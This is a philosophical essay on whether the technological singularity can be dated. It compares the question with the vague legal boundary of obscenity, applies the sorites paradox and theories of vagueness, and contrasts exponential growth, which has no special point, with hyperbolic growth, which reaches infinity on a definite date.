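The world might reach the singularity without passing through any borderline cases. An archivist could easily sort a collection that held only innocent comedies and hard-core pornography, however vague the word "obscene" is. So the argument also depends on the premise that the world would spend some time in a borderline state, and the comparison with obscenity is not evidence for or against that premise.

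There might also be an exact boundary that nobody can find. Some philosophers think vague words in general have such boundaries. If so, competent judges would disagree in the way the argument describes, even though some of them were right.

The other half of the conclusion, that the difference is real, is easier to defend. The statesman Edmund Burke wrote in 1770 that "no man can draw a stroke between the confines of day and night", though people can still tell light from darkness. If the lack of an exact boundary made "the singularity" meaningless, it would make "night" meaningless too. Kahn reaches a similar position without using the comparison, writing that whether we are in the singularity "may be a matter of interpretation" but that the acceleration of change is not up for debate. That phrase could mean that the word "singularity" is vague or that it has several senses, and Kahn's history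 of the term, from Vinge to Kurzweil, suggests that it does have several.

### Separate works and a stretch of time

A court judging whether a film is obscene has the finished film, and since *Roth* it has had to consider the work as a whole. Nobody therefore asked the justices at what point a longer love scene would have made *The Lovers* obscene. People do ask that kind of question about the singularity, because they want to know when, within a single history, the change took place.

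The defender can answer by treating the state of the world in each year as a separate work and asking a panel to sort the years into those before the singularity and those after it. If the panel cannot place some of the years in the middle, the boundary in time is vague too. A director could also turn obscenity into a series by making a hundred versions of the same film, each with one more second of explicit footage than the last. A jury that acquitted the first version and convicted the last would find it hard to say which version crossed the line.

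This answer shows that a stretch of time can have a vague boundary, as Burke's example of nightfall already did. But it also shows a difference between the two cases that makes the disagreements of 2026 weaker evidence. A jury can learn all it needs to know about a film's content by watching the film, whereas whether a particular year belongs to the singularity may depend on what happens afterwards. Historians may say that the singularity was already under way in 2026 if AI research speeds up enormously in 2027 and never slows down, but they may describe the same events as a boom that faded if progress stalls in 2027. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight, because from any point on an exponential curve the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat.

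So today's experts could disagree simply because they expect different futures. They may agree once they know what happened, and then their earlier disagreement would have come from missing facts and not from a vague word. The defender has to claim that some disagreement would survive even among historians who knew how everything turned out. That may well be true, since historians still argue about when the Industrial Revolution began, but nobody can show it by citing the disagreements of 2026.

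### Works that are both art and obscene

In ordinary speech, a work can be both art and obscene. A viewer may find a painting disgusting and sexually degrading and still think it is great. "Art" describes what kind of thing the work is and "obscene" describes how offensive it is, so no single line separates art from obscenity. By contrast, no moment can be both before and after the singularity, at least if "the singularity" has one meaning throughout.

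The defender can repair this by comparing the singularity with the boundary between obscene and not obscene, since those categories cannot overlap. The law also partly separates art from obscenity. Under *Miller*, a work with serious artistic value is not legally obscene, however explicit it is, so only art without serious value can also be obscene. But the comparison is then with a legal category that judges created for a purpose, and it loses some of the appeal of the original, which relied on what everybody supposedly knows about art.

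A period of transition could have features of the worlds before and after the singularity, so someone might see the overlap as a strength of the comparison. But such a period would be a mixture of different abilities, each of which is on one side or the other or in the doubtful region, and that doesn't make the period as a whole both before and after. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers that an AI model had produced, and by Kahn's account they left many mathematicians badly shaken. Yet Seth says that AI systems remain poor at commonsense reasoning and at physical tasks. The same months could therefore look like "after" to a mathematician and like "before" to a plumber. Similarly, a house with a finished kitchen and no roof is not both built and unbuilt, and people who disagree about what to call it are disagreeing about how much a roof matters.

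### Community standards and facts about machines

Under *Miller*, the same brochure can be obscene in one community and lawful in another, without either jury being mistaken. If the singularity were like that, it could have begun in San Francisco but not in Sydney. Few people who talk about it would accept this. Whether AI systems are doing the work that produces better AI systems seems to be a fact about laboratories and machines that does not depend on community standards.

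The defender can say that vagueness does not come from community standards. A man's height is a physical fact, but "tall" is still vague. Engineers could likewise measure exactly how much of the work on a new model the old model had done, and people could still disagree about whether that amount counts as a machine improving itself. Crowcroft describes the threshold as the point at which improvements in AI come *mainly* from AI that writes and optimises its own code, and he thinks this is slowly arriving. If "mainly" means more than half, the boundary is exact once engineers agree on how to measure the shares. If it means something looser, the boundary is vague, but not because of anybody's standards.

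Part of the legal test for obscenity is meant to have the same answer everywhere, as a question about self-improving machines would. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Supreme Court reviewed a Georgia jury's conviction of a cinema manager for showing the film *Carnal Knowledge*. The justices watched it and reversed the conviction because no jury could properly find the film patently offensive under the *Miller* test. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Court added that a work's serious value does not vary from one community to another, and that jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find such value in it.

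Some definitions of the singularity are closer to community standards than this objection allows. Kahn describes it as a turning point when AI drives change "faster than humans can keep up". Whether that point has arrived depends on which humans are asked and what counts as keeping up. OpenAI's proofs arrived in a single day, and mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. A payments clerk may have had no trouble keeping up with his own job that week. Different communities could therefore give different answers without any of them being wrong. This makes the comparison with obscenity work better for definitions based on human understanding than for those based on what machines do.

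### A court that can rule

The Supreme Court's judgement in *Jacobellis* ended the case by cancelling the conviction and the fine, whatever Ohio's prosecutors still thought of the film. Nobody has that kind of authority to decide when the singularity begins. Stripe (2026) wrote to its investors that the term was "fuzzy", but that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Stripe can decide this for its own planning, much as a family can decide that summer begins when the school term ends. The decision does not bind anyone else, and a company that chose 1 March would not be contradicting Stripe about any fact. The word "decided" is easily lost when the decision is reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) opens with the news that Stripe told its investors that 1 January marked the beginning.

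The defender can point out that the lack of a court removes a way of coping with vagueness but does not make the boundary any sharper. A ruling settles what happens to a particular film. It neither discovers an existing line nor draws a new one, since the Court spent years reversing convictions one at a time without saying what separated those works from the rest. If hundreds of rulings left the boundary of obscenity vague, a ruling on the singularity might leave its boundary vague too.

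But a court's ruling does have a date. The Court decided *Jacobellis* on 22 June 1964, and the conviction stood until that day and had no force afterwards. An official body could give the singularity a similar date by setting a threshold in advance, as institutions do for other gradual changes. The argument from obscenity is compatible with this, because its conclusion is only that there is no moment to *find*, and people might still make one.

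### Knowing it when one sees it

Stewart's "I know it when I see it" is the most famous part of the comparison, but it fits the argument worst. It implies that he could tell whether any film he saw was hard-core pornography. When a boundary is vague, such recognition is guaranteed only in clear cases. A judge may watch a borderline film repeatedly and still not know, and if he does feel certain, another judge may feel equally certain of the opposite.

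The promise was reasonable in *Jacobellis* because Stewart thought the film was a clear case. Marcus does something similar when he goes through several definitions of the singularity and concludes that "no matter how you slice it, we just are not actually there yet". He does not have to choose between them if the present falls clearly short of each. Altman and Musk have not given a clear definition, and they too seem to rely on recognising the singularity when they see it. One side sees it in 2026 and the other does not, so at least some of these people do not know it when they see it, unless they are using the word for different things.

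Recognition also depends on experience. Stewart could compare *The Lovers* with other films, including some he thought were plainly hard-core pornography. Nobody has lived through an earlier singularity. If the friend in the jasmi.news essay is right that people will know AGI when they see it, it is because they can compare a machine with the people around them, as they do every day. To recognize the singularity, they would have to compare their own time with a future they have only read about in essays and novels.

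Jefferson Public Radio's column *The Singularity Is Not Near—It’s Already Here* (2026) suggests that the singularity is less like an event than like "a current we're already swimming in", whose water slowly heats up, and that people may resemble the proverbial frog in the pot, which doesn't notice until it is too late. This is almost the opposite of Stewart's claim that he knew obscenity when he saw it, since the frog doesn't recognize what is happening to it. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* also includes the suggestion that it may be impossible to know exactly when we have crossed over, and Kevin Kelly writes in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the singularity will always seem about to happen, even if the shift has already passed.

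But the boundary that the frog fails to notice is exact. At a given pressure water boils at a specific temperature, and a cook with a thermometer could tell the frog when the water would reach it. No instrument could tell a judge whether a borderline film is obscene. So someone who says that the singularity is creeping up on people unnoticed, like the heat, has not yet given a reason to think that its boundary is vague in the way that the boundary of obscenity is.

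## Objections to calling the threshold vague

If the singularity had a vague boundary, there would be no last moment before it, as there is with boiling. But if no single small step brings the singularity about, it is unclear how a long series of small steps could.

Historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its name, the sorites paradox, comes from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. These two claims imply that a million grains are not a heap either, which is absurd.

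### One percentage point at a time

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains, a puzzle of this kind needs a scale that decides whether the word applies, steps that seem too small to matter, and a clear case at each end. For the singularity, the scale could be the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. At 0%, people do everything and the singularity has not arrived. At 100%, machines do everything, and for the sake of the example everyone agrees that it has arrived. The argument then runs:

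1. At 0%, the singularity has not arrived.
2. If it has not arrived at 0%, it has not arrived at 1%.
3. If it has not arrived at 1%, it has not arrived at 2%.
4. The same goes for every further step, up to the one from 99% to 100%.
5. So at 100%, the singularity has not arrived.

If a percentage point seems too big a step, the step can be a single hour of work instead. The argument also works in reverse. If the singularity has arrived when 100% of research is automated, and lowering that share by one point never undoes it, then it had already arrived when people did all the research.

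Someone who holds that only 100% counts can avoid the paradox, because on that view only the last step crosses the threshold. But that view sets a sharp boundary, and the paradox is a problem only for those who say there isn't one.

The same reasoning causes trouble in ordinary life. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives the example of a dieter who doesn't care how one chocolate affects her weight, and who could reasonably take the same attitude to every chocolate in the box. Similarly, a government that promised to act at the percentage point that made the difference could watch machines take over all of AI research without ever identifying a point at which to act.

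The argument relies on the rule that one percentage point never makes the difference to whether the singularity has arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* takes up the logician George Boolos's observation that this kind of rule has ridiculous consequences as well as plausible ones. Here, the rule implies that if the singularity has not arrived at 0%, it has not arrived at 100%. Nobody believes that, so the rule must be false. But in standard logic, if it is false that one point never makes the difference, then some point does. The objection is therefore that anyone who calls the threshold vague must either accept that the singularity can never arrive or admit that it has a sharp boundary.

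*Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth among the most popular philosophical theories of vagueness. They differ on whether there is a moment when the singularity occurs.

### A sharp line that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp boundary and that exactly one of the "if" premises is false. It might be the premise that if the singularity has not arrived at 57%, it has not arrived at 58%. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of the view, holds that removing one particular grain of sand turns a heap into something else, but that we can never know which grain it is.

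If the threshold is a sharp but hidden line, the singularity arrives at the exact time when the share of research done by machines rises past it. But nobody could ever name that time, even afterwards and with better records.

Williamson explains this ignorance by a margin for error. If the line is at 58%, an observer at 57% who says the singularity has not arrived is right. But her judgement is not fine enough to separate 57% from 58%, so she would have said the same at 58% and been wrong. She was therefore right only by luck, which is not knowledge. To *know* that the singularity has not arrived, she has to be far enough below the line that a small difference would not make her wrong.

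Williamson also has to explain why the line is at 58% rather than elsewhere. He answers that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, though in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. This is easier to believe of "tall" than of "singularity". People use "tall" every day to describe others of many different heights, whereas nobody has yet applied "the singularity has arrived" to an uncontroversial case, and those who use the word define it differently. It is hard to see how such sparse and inconsistent use could fix the boundary at 58% rather than 57%. An epistemicist can answer that nobody can calculate the boundary of "tall" from its use either, so the problem is not specific to "singularity".

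Williamson suggests that a statement is false when people are equally reluctant to say yes or no to it, since a statement that isn't true is false. By that rule, "the singularity has arrived" would be false in an evenly balanced case. But people would be equally reluctant to say that the age before the singularity was still going on, so the rule would make that statement false too, even though one of the two has to be true.

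Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, said that epistemicists must explain both why anyone should believe in these sharp lines and why we cannot find them. The margin for error helps only with the second, since it shows at most that we will not be able to locate the line if there is one, as Wright (2021) points out in *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox*. The reason to believe in the line has to come from elsewhere, and epistemicists mostly find it in logic. They would rather accept a hidden boundary than give up the standard rules of reasoning, which work well everywhere else.

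Other critics find the idea of a hidden line comical rather than merely unproven. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports Nicholas Smith's remark that we cannot even guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair, and Hartry Field's remark that a rational man cannot fear that he has just passed the threshold into being old. People can guess and fear things without evidence, so if they cannot do so here, perhaps it is because anyone who understands "bald" or "old" already knows that there is no such threshold.

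An epistemicist can reply with a series of bets. Suppose machines take twenty years to go from doing 0% of AI research to doing 100%. For each of the roughly 7,300 days, someone bets that it will not be the first day of the singularity. She would feel sure of winning each bet, but she can't win them all, because then the singularity would not have arrived on any day. She should therefore give each day at least a tiny chance of being the first.

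### A first day that is no particular day

Supervaluationists think she lost a bet, although there is no particular bet that she lost. Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) treats vagueness as a gap in a word's meaning. Fine invents a word, "nice", with two rules: a number is nice if it is greater than 15, and not nice if it is less than 13. The rules leave 13, 14 and 15 open, so arithmetic cannot settle whether 14 is nice. We can make the word precise in various ways by adding a rule for those numbers. Fine proposes that a vague sentence is true if it is true on *every* acceptable way of making the language precise, and false if it is false on every one.

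To apply this to the singularity, imagine that an acceptable line could fall at any whole percentage from 31% to 90%, which gives sixty possible lines. Then:

- "The singularity has arrived at 20%" is false, because 20% is below all sixty lines.
- "It has arrived at 95%" is true, because 95% is above all of them.
- "It has arrived at 60%" is neither true nor false, because it comes out true on thirty lines and false on the other thirty.
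- "There is a first percentage at which it has arrived" is true, because each of the sixty lines provides one.
- "That first percentage is 58%" is neither true nor false, because it comes out true on one line and false on fifty-nine.

Likewise, if the share rises steadily from day to day, it is true that the singularity has a first day, but it is not true of any particular day that it is the first. This also deals with the paradox. The general rule that one point never makes the difference is false, because wherever the line is drawn, some point does. Of the hundred "if" premises, forty are true and sixty are neither true nor false. Since none is false, it may be hard for that reason to say what is wrong with any one of them.

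Supervaluationists have to say that "there is a first day" can be true without being true of any particular day. This is strange, because normally, if somebody in a room has the key, there is a particular person in the room who has it. Supervaluationists can reply that mountains are already like this. There is only one Mount Everest, but nobody has decided exactly how much of the surrounding rock the name covers, so no particular stone is the last one on the mountain.

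On this theory, if a company named last Tuesday as the first day of the singularity, and Tuesday fell in the unclear period, its claim would be neither true nor false. There would be no undiscovered fact about whether Tuesday was the first day, whereas on Williamson's view there would be.

### Degrees of truth

Degree theorists hold that a sentence such as "He is bald" can be more or less true, rather than simply true or false, just as a person can be more or less bald. On the same imaginary figures, "the singularity has not arrived" could be completely true up to 30%, then become less true at a steady rate, reaching half true at 60% and completely false at 90% and above.

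This explains why the steps of the paradox are so tempting. Under a common rule dating back to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if" statement falls short of complete truth only by as much as its second part is less true than its first. Each of the sixty steps through the unclear region is therefore 59/60 true. Someone who accepts them all makes an error of only 1/60 at each step, but together these errors lead from a complete truth to a complete falsehood.

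A degree theorist, who holds that statements can be partly true, could ask how far the singularity has arrived instead of when it arrived. This approach suits a slow transition well. One could still name the day on which "the singularity has arrived" became half true, but someone would have to choose one half as the threshold, just as Kurzweil chose a factor of a billion.

Fine objected to degree theories of this kind. If a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both unsettled, but "the blob is pink *and* red" is false, because nothing can be both. Similarly, at 60% it would be half true that the singularity has arrived and half true that it has not. If the truth of a whole sentence depends only on how true its parts are, "it has arrived and it has not arrived" must be as true as "it has arrived and it has arrived". But the first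 is false because it contradicts itself, while the second is half true. Supervaluationists avoid this problem because no acceptable line puts a single moment on both sides. Edgington's version of the degree theory also avoids it, because it doesn't calculate the truth of the whole from its parts.

### Where the unclear region begins

The example treated 30% as clearly too early and 31% as unclear. But if no single percentage point can bring about the singularity, it is hard to believe that one could make its arrival *unclear*. Similarly, nobody can say exactly when the twilight between day and night begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that it can be unclear whether something is a borderline case.

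Someone who gives up on dating the singularity cannot date the start of the grey area instead, because "We entered the unclear period on 1 January" draws a sharp line just as "the singularity began on 1 January" does. A theory that divides history into before, unclear and after seems to replace one sharp line with two, and a theory with endless degrees of truth has a sharp line at every degree. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury said of such theories that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A degree theorist can reply that the model is imperfect but improves as degrees are added, just as a polygon becomes a better model of a circle as sides are added.

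Philosophers disagree about how serious higher-order vagueness is. Collins argues in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* that supervaluationism fails because of it and that fuzzy logic, a form of degree theory, may do better. Wright thinks it is an illusion. The figures of 31% and 90% only illustrate how the theories work and are not estimates.

### Amounts and criteria

The paradox is only part of the problem, though it looks like the whole problem because all these theories work best with a single quantity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two kinds of borderline case. It may be unclear whether a 180-centimetre man is tall, or whether a container is a vase or a bowl. Everyone agrees that height matters for the man, and the doubt is about how much is enough. With the container, people may also be unsure what matters, such as its shape or what its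 owner keeps in it.

Doubt about criteria can arise without a series of small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a riddle: if you cut one head off a two-headed man, have you decapitated him? Even if the axe fell at an exact second, the question would still have no answer.

A sudden event with an exact date would not guarantee that the singularity has one. For example, a laboratory could hand over the last of its AI research to machines at noon on a Monday and log the minute. Over the following years, AI might improve quickly while people still understood what the machines were doing and most of the economy changed no faster than before. Historians would know exactly when the handover took place but could still be unsure whether it was the singularity, because nobody has settled how much weight to give to self-improving machines and how much to the loss of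 human understanding.

Doubt about criteria also makes it hard to measure how far along the singularity is. Two reddish patches can differ in hue, brightness and saturation so that neither is redder than the other. Likewise, suppose that in one world machines do 90% of AI research and people can still follow it, while in another machines do 60% and nobody can follow it. Neither world is clearly further along.

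If people disagree about the singularity because they use the word for two different things, saying what they mean would end the dispute. It would not help people who already share a meaning if that meaning doesn't specify what counts as one.

### Does a vague line erase the difference?

Some people conclude that there is no real difference between the two sides of a threshold if nobody can say where one ends and the other begins. The philosophers Unger and Wheeler took this reasoning further. They accepted the paradox and concluded that words like "heap", "bald" and "rich" apply to nothing. On their view, the singularity would never arrive, whatever the machines did, because the term "the singularity" would also apply to nothing.

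The argument that a vague threshold is never crossed would also show that there are no rich people, so it isn't a special problem for the singularity. The argument that nothing is a heap can also be reversed to show that a single grain is one, and the paradox gives no reason to prefer either conclusion. Most philosophers therefore conclude that the reasoning is faulty. On all three main theories of vagueness, it is false that the singularity has arrived at 0% and true that it has arrived at 100%.

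A more careful critic can grant that the two ends differ but deny that anything momentous lies between them. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* takes this position on AGI, arguing that if AGI were such a momentous milestone, it should be obvious when somebody has built it. It concludes that AGI does not mark a discontinuity in what AI systems are like or in their effects, and that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses or policymakers.

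The argument is good against anyone who expects a sudden break. If the singularity must include a discontinuity, as in Eden's definition, then a series of small, unremarkable steps is evidence that there is no singularity. The argument is weaker against someone who claims only that the total change is enormous. A village can grow into a very different place, a city of ten million people, without the change being obvious to its residents in any single year.

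### Whether anyone could test the claim

A vague word is convenient for someone who wants to make an announcement. At 60% in the example, one company could declare that the singularity had arrived, a rival could deny it, and no measurement would show that either was wrong. jasmi.news expects a similar dispute over AGI. A company will claim to have reached it first, everyone will argue about whether it counts, and the world will look much as it did the day before.

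Vagueness is a problem only within the unclear region. A company that declared the singularity at 5% would be wrong under any reasonable threshold. But this helps little if the region is wide, and for the singularity it may well be, because it is unclear which criteria to use as well as how much is enough.

Philosophers disagree about what a person should say in the unclear region. One view is that she should say nothing either way. If you learn that your ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", you do not know that it is seaworthy and should stop believing that it is. By the same reasoning, both companies should withdraw their statements. Diana Raffman thinks instead that competent speakers may stop applying a vague word at any of several places. Working down through the ages of ballerinas, one speaker may stop saying "old" at 33 and another at 32, and neither makes a mistake. On her view,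 both companies may speak as they do, but neither may call the other wrong. An investor therefore learns from an announcement in the unclear region how the company uses the word, but not much about its machines.

An exact claim is easier to test than a vague one, even when it is poorly founded. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Nordmann describes a forecast about devices that send signals from a person's brain directly to a computer. The devices sent 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and the forecast was that they would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann called this mindless extrapolation because it ignored how hard a person has to concentrate to send each bit. He objects mainly that believers in the singularity extend curves without good reason and that nobody holds them to account, not that the term is vague. But the forecast included a speed and a year,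 so anyone could check it in 2020. If the forecast had been only that the singularity would be under way by then, its proponents could have disputed the result indefinitely.

People who call a question vague may stop looking for an answer that exists. An anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by following its ribs, even though the question sounds unanswerable. The philosopher Israel Scheffler thought that appeals to meaning should never end an inquiry, but one can see the risk without going that far. If somebody asks in which month machines first did more than half of a laboratory's programming, "it's vague" is a poor reply until someone has looked at the laboratory's records.

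### Whether "singularity" is the wrong word

In mathematics, a singularity occurs at a definite point. A sceptic can therefore ask why the word is used for a period with no clear start or end. On this view, defenders of the singularity should either say when it occurs or call it something else.

Blake Elias makes a version of this objection in an essay that calls the term "singularity" imprecise and unhelpful. He responds to Vinge's line about discarding our models by saying that scientists discard models all the time for more accurate or simpler ones, which doesn't require a singularity. He also argues that if the word refers to unpredictable change, there has already been plenty, and he cannot find a distinct point at which it started.

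One defense of the word is that names often outlive the ideas behind them. Physicists kept "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they had learned to split atoms. But nobody now makes plans that assume atoms are uncuttable, whereas people still take "singularity" to imply a date and ask when it will be. Nordmann thought the story appealed partly because it was simple, and a single decisive point is simpler than many overlapping changes. The objection is therefore a good reason to be careful with the word, or even to drop it, but it doesn't make it any less likely that machines will transform the world gradually.

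A better name does not remove the vagueness either. Elias proposes to talk about the moment when technology becomes "living", meaning that it would keep working and improving if all humans disappeared. This is clearer than "the singularity" because it replaces several criteria with one. If humans disappeared today, he points out, the data centres would rust and the factories would stop. But some machines would keep running for a while. If technology that kept itself going for an hour is not living, and technology that kept itself going for ten thousand years is, we can ask of every duration in between whether it is long enough.

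### Fixing the line by decision

The obvious remedy is to choose a number. An international body could define "the singularity" as the day on which machines first do 50% of AI research. The date would be as exact as the measurements allowed, and the paradox would disappear because the step from 49% to 50% would cross the threshold.

The objection to stipulating a precise threshold is that it replaces the original question with a new one. Suppose someone asks whether cutting off one of a two-headed man's heads decapitates him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answering by declaring that "decapitate" means "remove a head" changes the topic to something that merely sounds the same. A speaker also can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Listeners would take him to be using the word in a special way for a special purpose.

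Fine is more accepting of such a decision. He says it extends a word's meaning without changing it, provided that it only fills the gap. Ruling that 20 is not nice would contradict the original rules, but ruling that 14 is nice would not. By this test, a line at 50% would be acceptable in the example, but a line at 5% would not, because at 5% the singularity has clearly not arrived.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both can agree that the body did not discover that the singularity begins at 50%. Someone who put the line at 70% before the decision was not mistaken, and does not become mistaken afterwards by continuing to use the word in the old way. One can still judge the choice by whether it is simple, respects the clear cases, and is useful. Fifty per cent is simple and, in the example, respects the clear cases. Its usefulness depends on whether anything important happens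 around that point.

People who want an exact line often change what they measure as well as the amount required. According to a report in The Information, cited by jasmi.news, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft treated AGI as having arrived once OpenAI had systems that could reach $100 billion in profits. Lawyers can work with a figure like that more easily than with "human-level intelligence". But it doesn't show when machines match people. A company could make $100 billion by selling a popular system that was worse than people at most things, and a far more capable system might make nothing if its owner gave it away.

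### Toner's case against "AGI"

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks it is too late to rescue the term "AGI" and that people should move on. In *The term AGI is almost useless at*, she calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and argues that a cloud is useful from far away but useless from inside. She does not object to vagueness itself, since "love", "justice" and "freedom" are vague too.

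When people started using the term "AGI" in the early 2000s, each AI system could do one thing, such as filter spam or recognise a postcode. "AGI" could mean a system that matched people at most mental tasks, one that could learn any new skill, or one that could do most paid work. These were all so distant that it did not matter which one someone meant. If AI had then improved evenly, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

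Today's AI systems are far better than people at some things and worse at others, so they satisfy some definitions of AGI and fall well short of the rest. Toner notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. Three people can now discuss AGI and think they agree, although one means a chatbot with access to tools, another means machines that could run civilisation without us, and the third means an artificial mind that works exactly like a human brain.

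This complaint is mostly about rival criteria, so choosing a percentage would not answer it. Todd makes a similar point in *Do we already have AGI?*, using one demanding definition of AGI as AI that an employer would prefer to hire over a human for almost any job. He says today's systems clearly do not meet it, but that people may call them AGI if they want to, and that the purpose of a definition is to pick out something important.

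"The singularity" is a cloud of the same kind, and arguably a larger one, since it covers the machines, the speed of change and the limits of human understanding. In the 1990s it was so far off that Vinge could name four different routes to it without confusing anyone. By Toner's reasoning, the term becomes useless once some people can plausibly say they are inside it. Unlike other vague terms, it also has the disadvantage of sounding precise. In her first Substack post, Toner preferred "human-level AI" to "AGI" partly because it *sounds* vaguer, so people who hear it are more likely to ask what it means.

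Toner advises people to name the milestone they have in mind and say why it matters. Her examples include AI research that no longer needs people, AI that adapts to new work as well as people do, and AI that could keep itself supplied with energy and chips. These milestones also have unclear cases. If one engineer still signs a form every week, it is debatable whether the research is fully automatic, but people who disagree about this at least know what they are disagreeing about. Some of her other examples leave even less room for argument. If a forecaster says that civilisation's energy output will grow tenfold every year, people can check the figures without first deciding whether the singularity has begun.

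## Growth curves with and without a special point

Dating the singularity from a growth curve requires a point on the curve that differs from all the others. Exponential growth, the kind people mention most often when they talk about the singularity, has no such point. Even if civilisation's energy output grew tenfold every year, statisticians could not find the singularity in their figures, because every year would bring the same tenfold increase.

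### The knee of an exponential curve

A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same proportion over every period of the same length. In symbols, dx/dt = rx, where the rate of increase is always the same fraction r of the current amount. At 2% a year, the quantity doubles about every 35 years, whether it starts at one or at a million. Any stretch of the curve is therefore a vertically enlarged copy of any earlier stretch that covers the same length of time.

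Charts of exponential growth nevertheless seem to have a bend, or "knee", where a long flat stretch ends and a steep climb begins. Suppose something starts at 1 and doubles every ten years. On a chart covering 100 years, the curve ends at 1,024. By year 70 it has reached 128, only an eighth of the way up, so it looks fairly flat until then and seems to take off afterwards. If the chart covers 150 years instead, the curve ends at 32,768. The value at year 100 is now only 3% of the way up, and the take-off seems to come after year 120. However long the chart is, the knee appears about thirty years before its right-hand edge.

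The position of the knee in an exponential curve depends on how the graph is drawn. If the knee is defined as the point where the curve climbs at 45 degrees, stretching either axis moves it. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the page multiplies the quantity by the same amount, exponential growth is a straight line and has no knee.

### Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near

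In his essay for The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that if the singularity is the near-vertical part of an exponential curve, people will see it at the end of whatever chart they draw. He reproduces charts by Philip Winston that extend the same curve ten years at a time. In the first, the curve looks nearly vertical thirty years ahead. With ten more years on the chart, that point looks almost flat and a later one looks vertical. Kelly concludes that the idea of a singularity is meaningless, because it would have seemed imminent at every point in history.

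The argument shows that nobody can find a singularity in the shape of an exponential curve. An exponential process can still reach an important moment if something outside the curve sets a threshold. If water lilies double their area every day and cover a pond on the thirtieth day, that day matters because no open water is left. The date depends on the size of the pond, and in a pond twice as large the lilies would need one more day. Kurzweil's date of 2045 likewise depends on a threshold that he added to the curve.

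Kelly's main example, however, is Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which is not exponential. It plots the time from each major event in history to the next against how long ago the event happened, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line across millions of years. Kurzweil's line stopped thirty years before the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity seemed to be happening now. On such a line, the gap to the next event is always about the same fraction of the time left until the present, so the gaps shrink to nothing on a definite date, which is the present only because the chart counts time backwards from the present.

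Kelly says that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart and found the singularity in his own day. That would be true only if Franklin had also picked many major events from his own recent past. If he had used Kurzweil's list and stopped at his own time, the gaps between events would have levelled off at several decades instead of shrinking to nothing. So the straight line may mainly show that people count more events as major when the events are recent. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites a similar warning from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber about how Kurzweil selects the data for his plots.

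In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh notes that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which contains no mathematical singularity. The function 2ᵗ has a finite value and a finite slope at every moment, whereas 1/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. Walsh adds that whether growth in intelligence is exponential depends on the scale used, since exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale.

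Walsh places the technological singularity at the time when a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence *starts* to grow exponentially. This definition could give a date even though an exponential curve has no special point. If a bank raises the interest on an account from 2% to 20% one morning, the balance grows exponentially both before and after, but the morning of the change is easy to find. If the bank instead raises the rate a little every week for ten years, no single morning marks the change.

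### Growth that reaches infinity in fifty years

Hyperbolic growth has a special point. In its simplest form, dx/dt = kx², so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to x. Suppose x is 1 at the start and k is 0.02 a year. Growth begins at 2% a year, reaches 4% when x is 2, and 8% when x is 4.

The equation is easier to follow through 1/x, which starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 every year, reaching zero after fifty years. This gives x = 1/(1 − t/50). So x doubles to 2 at year 25, to 4 at year 37.5 and to 8 at year 43.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the fifty years, and x becomes infinite at year 50. Exponential growth at a steady 2% reaches only 2.7 by then.

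The hyperbola's special point stays at year 50 when the chart's scale changes. On a logarithmic scale, the curve still rises without limit as it approaches that year. Measuring progress as 1 − 1/x, which cannot exceed 1 for positive x, avoids the infinity and turns the hyperbola into a straight line, but the line still reaches its maximum of 1 at year 50. Walsh's point about scales therefore applies to a curve's steepness and to whether it reaches infinity, but not to the date.

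Hutter, who defines a singularity much as Kendiukhov defines a strong one, quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky that follows the same pattern. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research and that machines take over the research. Two years later they are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. If the doublings continue without end, the intervals add up to four years. We would need evidence from laboratories to know whether AI research would behave like this.

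Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Kendiukhov considers machine intelligence, A, that grows at a rate proportional to Aⁿ. If n is 1, growth is exponential, and A reaches infinity on a particular date only if n is greater than 1. But if the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, growth eventually outpaces every exponential curve, yet A is still finite on every date. Kendiukhov notes that Kurzweil's own estimates support this kind of growth.

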